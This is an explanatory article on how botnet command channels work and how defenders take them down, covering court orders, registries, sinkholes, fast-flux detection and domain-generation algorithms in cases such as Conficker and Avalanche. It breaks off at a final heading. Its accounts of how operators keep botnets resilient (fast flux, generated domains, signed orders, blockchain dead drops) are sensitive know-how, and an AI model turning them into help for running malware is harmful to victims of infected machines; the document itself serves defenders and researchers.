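# Malware command channels designed to resist seizure

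## How malware receives orders and what can be seized

Malware is software that someone installs on a computer without its owner's consent. Much of it does little until it receives instructions, such as which addresses to send spam to, which passwords to copy or which further program to install. A machine that takes such orders remotely is a bot, and all the machines under one operator make up a botnet. The command channel, or C2 (for "command and control"), carries orders out and stolen data back. Botnets vary widely in size. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017), Kelihos, a spam network, had between 25,000 and 100,000 machines in April 2017. BadBox 2.0, which runs on Android-based devices, had more than ten million when the US District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Preliminary Injunction Order*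 (2025) against it.

Cleaning every infected machine is impractical because the machines belong to strangers and run all sorts of software. The command channel is therefore a more attractive target, as Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues argued in *Beheading Hydras* (2013). A takedown is any action that cuts this channel, so that the bots stay infected but get no more orders.

### From start-up to the first order

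In the simplest case, the malware contains a single domain name. It runs when the computer starts and has to turn that name into a network address, the number that identifies a server. It queries a resolver, a lookup server usually run by the machine's internet provider or a public service. The resolver consults the registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com, and the registry's records lead it to the domain's name server. The name server supplies the address, and the resolver passes it back to the malware. The malware then connects, through the internet provider, to a server in a hosting company's data centre, and the server replies with an order. Well-built malware checks that the order came from the operator before acting on it.

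Several ordinary companies have now handled the exchange, most without knowing it. Each is a point of control, meaning it can remove, alter or block part of the channel.

The registrar that sold the operator the name can suspend it without a court order, after which lookups fail everywhere. Since April 2024, registrars that sell names under generic endings such as .com have also had a contractual duty to act. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, explains this duty in its *Advisory*. A registrar with actionable evidence that a name serves malware or a botnet must promptly stop or disrupt that use. ICANN sets no fixed deadline, but in its worked example of a phishing site, the registrar suspends the name within two business days. A registrar that finds one malicious name has no obligation to look for others in the same account, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report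 on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025). Registrar employees can also be corrupt. Nadji and colleagues report that the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed one to hand their domains back.

The registry can suspend or redirect any domain name under its top-level domain, whichever registrar sold it. Its contract lets it pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself, and ICANN considers the registry better placed to handle threats that span many registrars. Only the hosting company, however, can delete anything from a server, which is why the registries' own guide, *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021), calls a registry's options "limited and blunt".

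A resolver's operator can block a domain name by refusing to look it up or by returning a different address. Many do so under their own policies, as a security service. But the block affects only the machines that use that resolver, and malware can switch a machine to another one. DNSChanger changed the settings of about 300,000 machines to send their lookups to resolvers the attackers controlled. Defenders stopped this in 2011 by physically seizing the servers.

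The internet provider can block an address for its own subscribers, and it is the only party in the chain that knows which customer has the infected machine. It can act under its terms of service or a court order. In Microsoft's 2013 suit against the ZeroAccess botnet, a federal court in Texas ordered 45 American providers to block a list of addresses.

That leaves the hosting company, which can switch the server off. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes the routine response, in which someone reports the server's address and the host discards all traffic to it. Some hosts ignore every complaint, but other networks can then refuse to exchange traffic with them, as happened to a host called McColo in 2008. Nadji and colleagues note that spam fell by more than two-thirds, then climbed back to its normal level as the botnets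 found new hosts. An operator who still held the domain name only had to point it at another server. For this reason, seizing a domain name usually helps defenders more than shutting down the server behind it.

### What a court order adds

A company can choose to enforce its terms of service, but a court order can compel it to act, and can reach several companies at once before the operator hears of it. In the United States, this usually involves a civil suit in which a company or the government sues the operator, often as "John Doe" because the operator's identity is unknown, and asks for control of the domains or servers. If the court transfers them away from the operator, the takedown is a civil seizure.

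The plaintiff begins the suit by requesting a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning without notice to the other side. Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure permits this only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the defendant could be heard. The plaintiff must also explain why it gave no notice. In the Kelihos case, the US Department of Justice said that an operator with advance notice could quickly and easily alter the malware or move its domains and addresses. Once the companies have acted, the plaintiff notifies the defendants and the court considers a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer.

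Microsoft developed the private version of this procedure in 2010 against Waledac, a spam botnet that relied on 277 domain names. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015) describes the case in detail. Microsoft judged ICANN's ordinary dispute process too slow, since the operators could register new names while it ran. A federal court in Virginia ordered Verisign, the registry, to lock the names, and they were offline within 48 hours. The operators never appeared, so the court gave Microsoft the domains by default judgment. The judge who signs such an order has heard only one side, and in this case one registrant came forward who had passed control of his domain to someone else and said he knew nothing of any botnet. Microsoft bought the name from him and helped him clean his computer.

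Different plaintiffs must prove different things. Google, suing over BadBox 2.0, had to show irreparable harm, likely success on the merits, a balance of hardships in its favour and a benefit to the public, and it posted a $75,000 bond. The government can sue under two statutes, one against fraud and one against illegal interception. In the Kelihos case, it argued that it needed only to meet the statutes' conditions and show some danger that the violations would recur. It also applied for an order allowing it to collect routing data from the bots, and for a search warrant in case a court thought that its technical measures amounted to searching the victims' computers.

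Courts are in an awkward position when they give orders to registries and hosts, which are not defendants and have usually done nothing wrong. In Microsoft's 2011 case against Rustock, another spam botnet, the court asked what legal basis it had for commanding them, and Microsoft cited the All Writs Act of 1789. The BadBox order relies on the same act to require registries to move the listed domains to a registrar of Google's choosing, normally within three business days, or five if the existing registrar does not help. It only asks hosting companies to use their best efforts to block traffic, disable servers and keep quiet until the work is finished, so Google still depended on their goodwill. Goodwill also matters abroad. When the Department of Justice acted in 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet that stole bank passwords, some of the domain companies were in Singapore, Britain and Australia,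 and Hiller records that they cooperated voluntarily.

Whether restraining orders suit this work is disputed. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) objects that they were never designed for a problem like global cybercrime. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, a reply in Lawfare by a manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and a litigation lawyer, argues that such remedies let courts adapt to new technology where an award of damages would achieve nothing. Microsoft has a stake in the question, since the Department of Justice's Kelihos filing lists eight of its botnet suits between 2010 and 2015. Courts have continued to grant the orders. Internet Cases (2026) reports one from May 2026, again granted to Microsoft without notice, against people accused of selling fraudulent certificates that make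 malware look like trusted software.

### Finding the operator again

Operators routinely lose servers and can replace them cheaply. Telling the bots where the new server is is harder, because the lost server was the channel for sending that message. Malware already on a machine must find the operator's current server using only what its code contains, such as a list of domain names, a rule for computing them, the address of a public page to check, or the addresses of other infected machines. This step is called the rendezvous, and it is the central problem for both sides because a defender with a copy of the malware can read the same code.

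Computers infected with Kelihos passed orders among themselves, so the police had no central server to seize. But a computer that could reach none of the others fell back on a few domain names fixed in its code, which the FBI called "Golden Parachute Domains". American registries could redirect three of these domains. The US Department of Justice told the court that the rest of its plan would fail if the operator kept them, because he could use them to recapture his machines.

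Nadji and colleagues built a system to find such fallbacks in advance. It runs a malware sample under five sets of conditions, including some in which the main server seems to have vanished, and records what the sample tries to reach each time. Some samples only retry the addresses they already have, while others switch to other infected machines or to a domain-generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a changing list of domain names. They argue that a takedown is futile if it misses the backup. In 2013 they also estimated that action on domain names alone could disable 42 of the 45 botnets then active, but nobody carried out the 42 takedowns to check this.

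Raghuprasad writes that a defender needs to identify only a single link to disrupt an operation, which is true of malware that contains only one address. Operators have known this for decades, and much of their engineering has gone into adding links or putting them where defenders can't reach them. An early example was fast flux, which rapidly rotates the addresses behind one name. A recent example is storing the server's address in a public blockchain.

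### What a defender can do with a captured channel

A defender who gains control of a domain usually points it at a sinkhole, a server that receives the bots' connections and gives them no orders. The defender counts the bots and passes their addresses to internet providers, who can warn the owners. A sinkhole could also collect stolen passwords, so the legal papers tend to limit what it collects. The FBI designed the Kelihos sinkhole not to decrypt or capture content, and the Coreflood order allowed the government to record only each machine's address and port and the time of contact.

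Even a defender who holds the domain, the server and a full copy of the malware often can't order it to delete itself. An operator can sign every order with a private key, a secret number that only the operator has. The malware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one, and it ignores any order that fails the check.

A defender can isolate bots without a valid signature, because isolating them only requires withholding orders. Signatures still make this more work, because a bot that gets no valid reply may try the next name on its list, and the defender then has to block the other routes too.

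Even when bots will accept a defender's commands, the law limits what the defender can do. The court order in the Coreflood case let the FBI's substitute servers send a stop command, but only to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. According to the government's evidence, the operation as a whole removed the malware from about 90% of infected American machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the takedown but considered the command too risky. The FBI obtained written consent from each owner to delete the malware. In the Kelihos case, the FBI proposed to send no commands. It would instead reply to the bots with the sinkhole's address in place of the addresses of other infected machines.

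Isolation also has to be maintained. The malware is still on the machine, and if a captured domain's registration lapses, the operator can register it again. The findings in the Waledac case recommended Microsoft as the domains' new owner partly because it was willing to pay for the renewals.

### Four questions to ask of any channel

1. What is fixed in the malware? This is the part that the operator cannot change without reaching the bots. Rustock's bots took instructions from particular server addresses, so redirecting domain names would not have been enough, and US marshals went into data centres with Microsoft's experts to take the machines. By one count Rustock's spam fell from one or two thousand messages a second to one or two.

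2. Who can change the answer that the malware receives? For a .com name it is one registry under an American court's jurisdiction. For a list of generated names it may be dozens of registries in as many countries. For a blockchain record it may be nobody, although the companies whose servers read the record for others can decline to pass it on.

3. Who else would a block harm? Registrars and registries can suspend only a whole domain, with its email and every subdomain. ICANN gives the example of a car dealership's domain on which one franchisee's subdomain hosts a phishing page. It advises the registrar to contact the owner and leave the domain up.

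4. How fast can the operator replace what is lost? Three business days is quick for a court order and slow for someone who can register a new domain in minutes. This explains the secrecy clause in the BadBox order, and also the provision that lets Google come back to the court with more domains.

FIRST, an association of incident response teams, has applied similar reasoning to the whole domain name system. Its matrix lists 21 abuse techniques and the parties that can detect, mitigate or prevent each one, as Help Net Security's *DNS abuse* describes. For command channels, the points of control are roughly as follows.

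| Channel | Registrar or registry | Hosting company | Resolver operator or internet provider | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed server address | No name to act on | Can switch off the server | Provider can block the address for its customers | Police or marshals can seize the hardware |
| Fixed domain name | Can suspend or redirect it | Can switch off the current server | Can block the name for their users | – |
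| Domain name with rotating addresses (fast flux) | Can suspend or redirect it | Little effect, as other addresses take over | Can block the name for their users | – |
| Generated domain names (DGA) | Can block or redirect names that defenders compute in advance | Can switch off the current server | Can block the computed names for their users | – |
| Dead drop (a public post or file that holds orders or an address) | Could act only against the whole service | Can switch off the server that the post names | A block harms the service's other users | The platform can delete the post or account |
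| Domain name registered on a blockchain | No ordinary registrar or registry to ask | Can switch off the current server | Can refuse to look up such names | Services that translate the names can refuse them |
| Blockchain transaction or smart contract (a program stored on the chain) | No power over the record | Can switch off the server that the record names | Can block known gateways, at a cost to other users | Gateway companies can refuse requests |
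| Peer-to-peer botnet | Can redirect fallback domains, if there are any | Can switch off supporting servers | Provider can warn customers with infected machines | A defender can join the network and misdirect the bots |

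## Taking down domains that rotate through many addresses

An operator with a single server loses it when the hosting company acts on a complaint. Fast flux hides that server behind many infected machines. The operator points the domain name to those machines' addresses and changes the set every few minutes. The domain name stays the same, so defenders can try to take down the domain instead.

### How the rotation works

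The idea came from ordinary websites. A busy site often lists several addresses under one name to spread visitors across its servers. Holz, Gorecki and colleagues (2008) found in *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks* that almost 33% of the 500 most popular sites did so. Each address record also has a lifetime, which is how many seconds a resolver may reuse the answer before asking again.

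In single flux, the operator fills these records with the addresses of infected machines and gives them a short lifetime. When a bot looks up its command server, the resolver might return five addresses, all of them home computers in different countries. The bot connects to one, which runs a small relay program that passes the request to the real server and carries the reply back. Ten minutes later the records have expired, and the next lookup returns five other computers. The short lifetime also makes up for unreliable relays, because their owners can switch them off at any moment and a dead one soon drops out of the answers. Scam and phishing sites use the same arrangement, and most of the early measurements come from them.

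Single flux leaves a fixed name server that someone could shut down, so double flux rotates the name servers too. The *SSAC Advisory on Fast Flux Hosting and DNS* (2008), from ICANN's security committee, describes how the operator makes infected machines the domain's name servers and uses a script to keep changing their addresses in the domain's registration record. Each address commonly has a lifetime of one to three minutes. A resolver sends its query to one of the infected machines, which forwards it to a hidden name server that answers the resolver directly.

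Many criminals rent the infected machines that their domains rotate through. ICANN describes a trade in which one person infects the machines, another runs them as a relay service and checks which still respond, and a third pays to put a site behind them.

### Why removing machines achieves little

Holz and colleagues looked up 33 fast-flux domains every five minutes for seven weeks in 2007 and collected 18,214 addresses. A complaint about one address goes to an internet provider whose customer is another victim, and if it succeeds, the operator loses one relay. Blocking addresses works no better because, according to *Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, an address is out of use by the time anyone blocks it. One hosting service advertised this to criminals, promising that only the relays would end up on blocklists, not customers' own servers.

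Finding the server behind the relays would help more. Holz and colleagues suggest that an internet provider with a relay on its network could send a request through the relay and watch where it goes. This requires the provider's cooperation, and the operator can still replace the server.

Suspending the domain name disables every relay at once, whichever machines are in rotation. It also defeats double flux, because the registry no longer points to the name servers. In a sample of spam from August 2007, Holz and colleagues found 563 distinct fast-flux domains, of which 536 ended in .com or .cn, so two registries could have removed 95% of them. A later study of nearly 1,000 fast-flux domains, reported by CircleID (2008), found them spread over more endings and significantly more registrars, although only a handful of botnets used them. Most of the domains had lain dormant for over 30 days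 before use, so registrars had time to investigate them but little activity to examine.

### Spotting a fluxing domain

Defenders have to distinguish these domains from ordinary ones before they can suspend or block them. Holz and colleagues designed a test that needs only two lookups, the second made just after the first answer expires. It counts the different addresses returned and the networks they belong to, where a network is an autonomous system, a part of the internet run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. Legitimate sites tend to keep their addresses within one network, whereas a malware operator has to use infected machines wherever they are.

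The test first sets aside names whose records last 1,800 seconds or more, since these change too slowly for fast flux. Short lifetimes alone prove little, because about 43% of the popular sites that the researchers checked had them too. They then fitted a formula to 128 fast-flux domains that they had verified by hand and 5,803 ordinary ones:

score = 1.32 × addresses + 18.54 × networks

A score above 142.38 indicates fast flux. One extra network raises the score by the same amount as 14 extra addresses. The researchers also tried counting name servers, but this added nothing and got a weight of zero.

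Myspace, then one of the most visited sites, returned the same three addresses each time. They differed only in their last number, so they presumably belonged to one network:

3 × 1.32 + 1 × 18.54 = 22.50

That is far below the threshold, and the one-hour lifetime of its records would have excluded Myspace anyway.

The fluxing domain came from a spam email of July 2007, and its records lasted 600 seconds. The first lookup returned five addresses in four networks:

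5 × 1.32 + 4 × 18.54 = 80.76

This is still too low. The second lookup returned five entirely new addresses. Holz and colleagues don't list their networks, but three new ones would be enough:

10 × 1.32 + 7 × 18.54 = 142.98

When the researchers tested the method on domains held back from the fitting, it was right 99.98% of the time.

### False alarms

A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of a site on servers around the world and sends each visitor to a nearby one. It also gives its DNS records short lifetimes so that it can steer visitors away from a congested server. In 2007 the images on *PC World*'s website came from Akamai, a large CDN, with records that lasted 20 seconds, compared with 600 for the spam domain. The two could still be told apart by score, because Akamai returned two addresses, both on its own network, which gave it a score of 21.18.

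That distinction has since weakened. DomainTools' *Finding Fast Flux Fully Qualified Domain Names* describes a trial of the same formula on live records in 2025. One flagged name, which appears to belong to a CDN, had ten addresses in seven networks and scored 142.98, the same as in the calculation above. Another looks like a cryptocurrency "seeder", which gives new users the addresses of other participants' machines. It returned 21 addresses in 21 networks and scored 417.06. Changing the weights would hardly help with the seeder, since it does point to scattered machines that belong to strangers. Unlike the owners of machines in a botnet, these owners agreed to take part.

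Parked domains, which their owners point at a meaningless address until they need them, may also cause confusion. In *Open-source Measurement of Fast-flux Networks While Considering Domain-name Parking*, Metcalf, Ruef and Spring set out to measure how much these domains matter.

For a large resolver, an error rate of 0.02% would mean 2,000 mistakes in ten million names, and each mistaken block cuts users off from a working service. The usual remedy is a list of exceptions. The DomainTools program skips Akamai, Netflix and dozens of other known services before it computes anything, and the NSA and its partners also recommend exempting expected CDNs.

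Watching a domain for longer also helps distinguish fluxing from a CDN. Holz and colleagues found that a CDN's count of addresses soon levels off while a fluxing domain's keeps climbing, in one case past 600 within 12.5 hours. But waiting leaves less harm to prevent, because most of the harm from fluxing domains comes within a few days of their first use, according to the 2025 advisory.

### Storm and the 2008 advisory

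Fast flux spread quickly. A study of spam from November 2006 identified no fast flux domains, though Holz and colleagues suspect it missed some. By August 2007, they found that almost 30% of the domain names advertised in their spam sample used fast flux.

The best-known user of fast flux was Storm, a worm whose bots passed orders among themselves. Storm used it to distribute its program file to new victims. Over four weeks, a single Storm domain returned more than 50,000 addresses. These addresses also exposed the botnet, since each one pointed to a suspected infected machine. The machines served the current version of the malware to anyone who requested it, so researchers could download each update to study.

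ICANN's security committee concluded in 2008 that dismantling botnets was not stopping fast flux, because malware such as Storm infected computers faster than anyone could clean them. The committee turned to registrars because double flux depends on constant changes to name-server records, which registrars can see and slow down. It listed several measures, including checking with the domain's registered contact before making a change, preventing scripted changes and refusing record lifetimes below about 30 minutes. The committee judged that these measures appeared to work but that registrars did not apply them uniformly. The measures do not affect single flux, because the operator changes addresses on his own name server.

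The advisory was not binding. Registrars set their own abuse policies, and since rotating addresses is not illegal in itself, a complainant had to show what crime the domain served. A court order could take days or weeks, while responders wanted a site down within hours. ICANN then set up a working group. Harley (2009), a malware researcher, thought its work was mainly data collection and "no quick fix". Registrars were not required to act against malware and botnets until 2024.

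### The 2025 advisory and its critics

In April 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand declared fast flux a national security threat. They said that Hive and Nefilim ransomware attacks had used fast flux, and that Gamaredon, a Russian state-sponsored group, uses it to get around address blocking. They also warned that some "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints, now sell fast flux as an extra.

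The agencies' main request was for protective DNS services, which are resolvers that refuse to look up malicious names, to develop ways to detect fast flux accurately and quickly enough to block it, and to share what they find. The agencies also told customers to ask whether their provider covers fast flux, because some may not.

The evidence behind the warning is thin. NSA and its partners cite security companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 for the groups they name, and add examples of criminal advertising, but they give no count of domains, victims or unprotected networks. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Advisory*, a notice from the US brokerage industry's regulator, notes that the warning cites no specific incidents. NCSC NZ's *Joint Guidance* says that the New Zealand agency, which co-wrote the warning, would add fast-flux indicators to its blocking feed "if they become available", which suggests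 the agencies had no list of domains ready to share.

Some critics also complained that the agencies had presented an old technique as new. The agencies had called the threat "ongoing", and the word "new" came from press coverage such as TechRadar's *FBI, CISA warns of new Fast Flux DNS evasion*.

A stronger objection is that fast flux is rare and defenders already know how to beat it. Infoblox, which sells protective DNS, makes this case in two responses. *Disrupting Fast Flux and Much More with Protective DNS* says that researchers described the technique in 2007, that few attackers use it and that blocking the domain defeats it. In *Disrupting Fast Flux with Predictive Intelligence*, Infoblox adds that it had seen no recent fast flux activity and argues that using many addresses makes a domain easier to spot. It believes attackers have moved on to traffic distribution systems, advertising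 technology that decides which visitors reach the malicious page. The researcher who wrote up the DomainTools trial, and who had served on ICANN's working group, had also believed that fast flux had largely faded.

Fast flux was still in use in 2024. In *On the Move*, Godinho, working for the security company Bitsight, tracked one double-flux service through that year and found 193 domains and 2,960 addresses in 73 countries. Of the 87 domains whose use Godinho could identify, 44 were command servers. One customer of the service was a botnet built with SmokeLoader, malware that criminals can buy as a service. Other sellers charged $200 to $700 a month for fast flux. Kelly (2026), in *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux*, reported that researchers at another security company became customers of such a service and found an active global phishing operation.

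All three companies have something to sell, and their findings are compatible. A service with 193 domains can be a serious problem for its victims and still be rare in the traffic that Infoblox sees. Registrars could work through 193 domains by hand, yet the number of active domains held steady all year. Either few people complained or customers replaced their lost domains cheaply, and Godinho's data can't show which. The data do show that customers shared name servers, which gave defenders a way to find new domains. Godinho watched the network and spotted one phishing domain two days after it was registered.

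The agencies answer the criticism that fast flux is old news by saying that many networks still don't block it. CISA calls the gap one "commonly found in network defenses", and a threat researcher quoted in SC Media's *NSA* warned organisations not to assume that anyone blocks it by default. This is plausible, since the protection Infoblox's customers have doesn't help a company that relies on lists of bad addresses. But nobody in the dispute gives a figure for how many networks are exposed. The agencies and Infoblox both recommend blocking the domain name as a remedy.

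Suspending a domain name cuts off malware only if it has no other way to reach its command server. *Dysphoria IoT Botnet Adds Blockchain C2 and Victim Relays After JackSkid Disruption* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a botnet whose operators still use infected devices as relays but have moved their names to blockchains. Other operators kept ordinary domain names but used more of them. Avalanche, a criminal hosting network that police dismantled in 2016, combined fast flux with malware that could compute new names from the date.

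## Blocking domains that malware generates from the date

Defenders can suspend a domain name once they know it, so some operators stopped relying on any particular name. Their malware contains a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a list of names from an input called the seed. When the seed is the date, every infected machine computes the same list on the same day without being sent a message. The operator runs the same algorithm, registers a name from the list and points it at their server. The bots try the names in turn, getting an error for each unregistered one, until they reach the operator's server.

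If defenders suspend that name, the operator registers another from the same list or waits for the next day's list. Defenders have to block every name, because he needs only one to work. He can also wait to register a name until he needs it, so there is no suspicious domain to find beforehand. But because the date is public, a defender who recovers the routine from the malware can compute next month's names as easily as the operator can. This fails only for the few families whose seed is a figure nobody knows in advance, such as an exchange rate.

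### From malware sample to blocked name

Analysts first recover the algorithm by reverse-engineering the malware. Operators disguise the code to slow them down, but the delay may be short. The third version of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, was heavily disguised and began to spread on 4 March 2009. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) published a first account of its algorithm four days later in *Conficker C Analysis*.

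The analysts' copy of the algorithm has to match the original exactly, including its mistakes. *DGArchive* (Plohmann, 2015) lists several malware families that use only 25 of the 26 letters in their domains, perhaps because of a programming error. Plohmann also found 32 domains registered exactly one month after the malware would have tried them, and suspects that a defender had misread the algorithm.

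The analysts then run their copy with future dates. They need to hold each name for longer than its one day because some machines look it up early or late, perhaps due to wrong clocks. In *Proactive Detection of Algorithmically Generated Malicious Domains*, Spaulding, Park and colleagues examined lookups from July 2012 at Verisign, the registry for .com. The average Conficker name received almost 200,000 lookups on its day, and lookups were also clearly higher than normal on the days before and after.

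Defenders next check for collisions, which are generated names that someone already uses. Plohmann found 9,646 names that had owners before the malware appeared. About 90% came from algorithms that join dictionary words, and most of the others were five or six letters long. Defenders can therefore block long random strings with little risk, but they have to check short names and names made of dictionary words one by one.

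Anyone can register a generated name through a registrar, for a fee, and point it at a sinkhole. A registry can reserve the name so that nobody can buy it, but the bots get an error and defenders don't learn where the bots are. If the operator already owns the name, someone with legal authority has to seize it.

Spaulding and colleagues also tried to identify generated names without the algorithm. Their program looks for names that do not exist yet but that many machines already request. It recognised Conficker's names two days ahead with 99% accuracy, but it also flagged 1.7% of harmless names. Verisign saw requests for more than 350 million nonexistent .com names on a typical day. A 1.7% error rate would therefore produce about six million false alarms daily, which makes recovering the algorithm a much safer basis for blocking.

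### Paying for names: Srizbi and early Conficker

When the hosting company McColo went offline in November 2008, Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets, lost its servers, and its bots began looking for new ones at domain names they generated. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the security company FireEye, working with Microsoft, Verisign and others, kept the operators from regaining control for about two weeks by registering the names first. FireEye then could no longer fund the registrations, and the operators took the botnet back. The method had worked, but the defenders would have had to keep buying names for as long as the infected machines existed.

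Conficker made blocking more expensive. Its first version, Conficker A, generated 250 names a day under five top-level domains, including .com. Conficker B, which followed in late December, generated another 250 under eight. The firm Support Intelligence began registering 500 of these names a day with its own money. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost of such an effort at thousands of dollars a day, with no foreseeable end.

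By late January 2009 Support Intelligence was asking ICANN for help. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that other companies had begun to contribute, but that Neustar, the registry for .biz, concluded the arrangement could not last. On 3 February registries, researchers, ICANN and the FBI met in Atlanta and agreed that the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz would block the names themselves, so that nobody would have to buy them. ICANN waived its own fees, which no registry had asked it to do before. China's registry, whose cooperation the group had doubted, soon agreed as well. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it held every name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

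### Conficker C and the cost of one missed name

The operator responded within weeks by releasing Conficker C, which Microsoft calls Conficker.D in *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). From 1 April 2009 it computed 50,000 domain names a day under 110 top-level domains. Each machine picked 500 of them at random and tried each one once.

Suppose the defenders miss a single name and the operator registers it. The chance that a given machine tries that name is

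500 / 50,000 = 1%

so the operator reaches about 1% of his machines that day. If the defenders miss one name every day for 30 days, the chance that a machine avoids all of them is

0.99³⁰ = 0.74

and about 26% of the machines have reached the operator by the end of the month. (Conficker C can pick the same name twice, but this barely changes the result.)

If the operator registers *k* missed names in one day, he reaches a share of 1 − (1 − *k*/50,000)⁵⁰⁰.

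| Names missed per day | Machines reached in one day | Machines reached in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | Nearly all |
| 431 | 99% | Nearly all |

These are upper limits, which would be reached only if every machine stayed on long enough to finish its 500 tries. Finishing took more than four hours in tests by Porras and colleagues.

The last row shows the effect of a single uncooperative registry. Conficker C chose among 116 suffixes, because a few countries use more than one, so each suffix received about 431 names a day. If one registry blocked none of the names under its suffix, the operator could buy them all and reach nearly every machine. That would cost about as much as the early defenders had been paying, and the registry might notice hundreds of random names selling in a day.

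Conficker A and B left defenders less room for error. Each machine tried all 250 names several times a day, so a single unblocked name let the operator reach every machine that was online. The Rendon Group reports that on 10 and 17 March the defenders missed two names, largely through mistakes in preparing the lists, and more machines upgraded to Conficker C. In all, nearly a million machines upgraded. The new version's list was 200 times as long, but the operator could reach far fewer machines through any single name.

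ICANN had about three weeks to find someone with authority at each of more than 100 national registries, which it had never tried to do in an emergency. It sent each registry its own list of names to block. Most cooperated, but a few replied that their countries' rules forbade blocking the names, some wanted a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Piscitello points out that when the list changes daily, waiting even one day for a court can delay the response. Afilias, which supported 15 domain endings, told InternetNews.com that it had blocked over 300,000 Conficker names and expected to pass a million within the year.

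The group also had to investigate domains that already had owners. It took down those it could not verify as legitimate, and occasionally shut down a genuine site, which it restored after the owner complained. No regulator supervised these decisions. The Rendon Group considers the error rate surprisingly low and the takedowns essential, though it acknowledges that some might question the authority behind them.

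Nearly all of the 15 members the Rendon Group interviewed said they had kept the operator from controlling his botnet, but they were judging their own work, and millions of machines remained infected. Conficker C also no longer relied only on the domain names, because infected machines could pass files directly to one another. On 7 April 2009, an update sent this way installed spam software and a fake antivirus program. Some members came to believe that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust them.

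The blocking itself was still in place in July 2012. That month the algorithms of Conficker A and B produced 15,500 names, and Spaulding and colleagues found only 30 of them registered and active under .com or .net. They do not say whether those 30 belonged to defenders, ordinary owners or criminals.

### Who registers generated names

Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016) examined this contest across many botnets in *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*. They rebuilt the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants, computed the domain names in advance and checked the registration status of more than 18 million of them.

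Plohmann had presented registration figures in December 2015, leaving out Conficker because its 125 million names would have far outnumbered the rest. Of about 18.5 million names, 115,079 had been registered, or 0.62%. Defenders made most of these registrations, with takedowns of three botnets, Bamital, CryptoLocker and Gameover Zeus, accounting for 72.56%. Excluding those and the 9,646 names that had owners before the malware appeared leaves about 22,000, or one in 840 of all the names. This remainder includes other defenders' sinkholes and parked domains, so the malware operators registered fewer than that. Plohmann had no independent record of who registered each name and had to infer it from the domain's history.

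Blocking is lopsided work, but Plohmann's comparison of 40 malware families suggests that it is worth doing. Of these families, 28 had no way to reach their operator except through generated domains, so a complete block would have cut them off. Defenders could compute the names in advance for 38 of the 40, because the names either depended on the date or never changed.

Different malware families also almost never generated the same name. When a customer's machine requests a generated name, the resolver operator can therefore usually tell which malware the machine has, even if the name is unregistered. Plohmann and colleagues conclude that computing names in advance identifies malware families reliably.

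### Avalanche: sorting harmless names from malicious ones

Avalanche sold fast flux and domain registration to other criminals. Miedema (2022), in *Behind the Botnet*, studied evidence from the German police investigation and found that Avalanche earned an average of $7,500 a month from 59 customers. Closing it took a four-year investigation with support from authorities in 30 countries. On 30 November 2016, the authorities made five arrests, took 260 servers offline and suspended over 800,000 domain names, most of them not yet registered.

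The infected machines kept computing names, so the authorities had to repeat the exercise. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) reports that the authorities processed around 850,000 names a year from 2016 to 2018. In 2019 they looked five years ahead and processed almost two million. In January 2020, machines at more than two million network addresses were still trying to reach Avalanche.

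The registry could block names that nobody owned. For each registered name, investigators had to decide whether to seize it and point it at a sinkhole or leave it with its owner. In 2017 they sorted 2,542 registered names by hand and judged 1,397 of them, or 55%, harmless. In 2018 the harmless share was 72%. Seizing every registered name on the list would therefore have affected more innocent owners than criminals. One of the harmless names was the French word for "trees" followed by .com.

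Investigators could not use the usual signs of a malicious domain. The malware had not contacted these names yet, so there was no bad behaviour to observe, and connecting to a site might have alerted its owner. Bulk registration exposes spammers, but an operator with a DGA needs only a few domains. In the 2017 and 2018 rounds, 93.5% of the malicious names were registered in groups of fewer than ten at the same registrar on the same day.

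Le Pochat and colleagues therefore trained a program on data about how owners register and run their domains. It classifies the clearer cases and passes the most difficult ones to investigators. Information about timing helped most and is also the hardest for an operator to fake. Registrars' records of who owns a domain also greatly improved the results.

The combined system classified 97.6% of the 2017 and 2018 names correctly and reduced the manual work in the 2019 round by 76.9%. A 2.4% error rate would mean 34 wrong decisions among the 1,416 names sorted in 2018. A harmless site seized by mistake could stay offline for a long time, since challenging a seizure is slow and opaque. If a malicious name were left alone, the operator could use it to regain control of the infected machines.

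### Necurs in 2020

Microsoft used the same approach in March 2020 against Necurs, a botnet that sent spam and distributed other malware. Plohmann had counted 3,551,232 domain names generated by Necurs up to the end of 2015, only 295 of which were registered.

Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in New York to take over the Necurs botnet's infrastructure in the United States. It also announced that it had computed more than six million domain names that Necurs would generate over the next 25 months, about 8,000 a day, and had reported them to registries around the world. The order did not bind registries abroad, and the six million figure includes every name Microsoft computed, whether or not a registry blocked it.

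### What registries can do now

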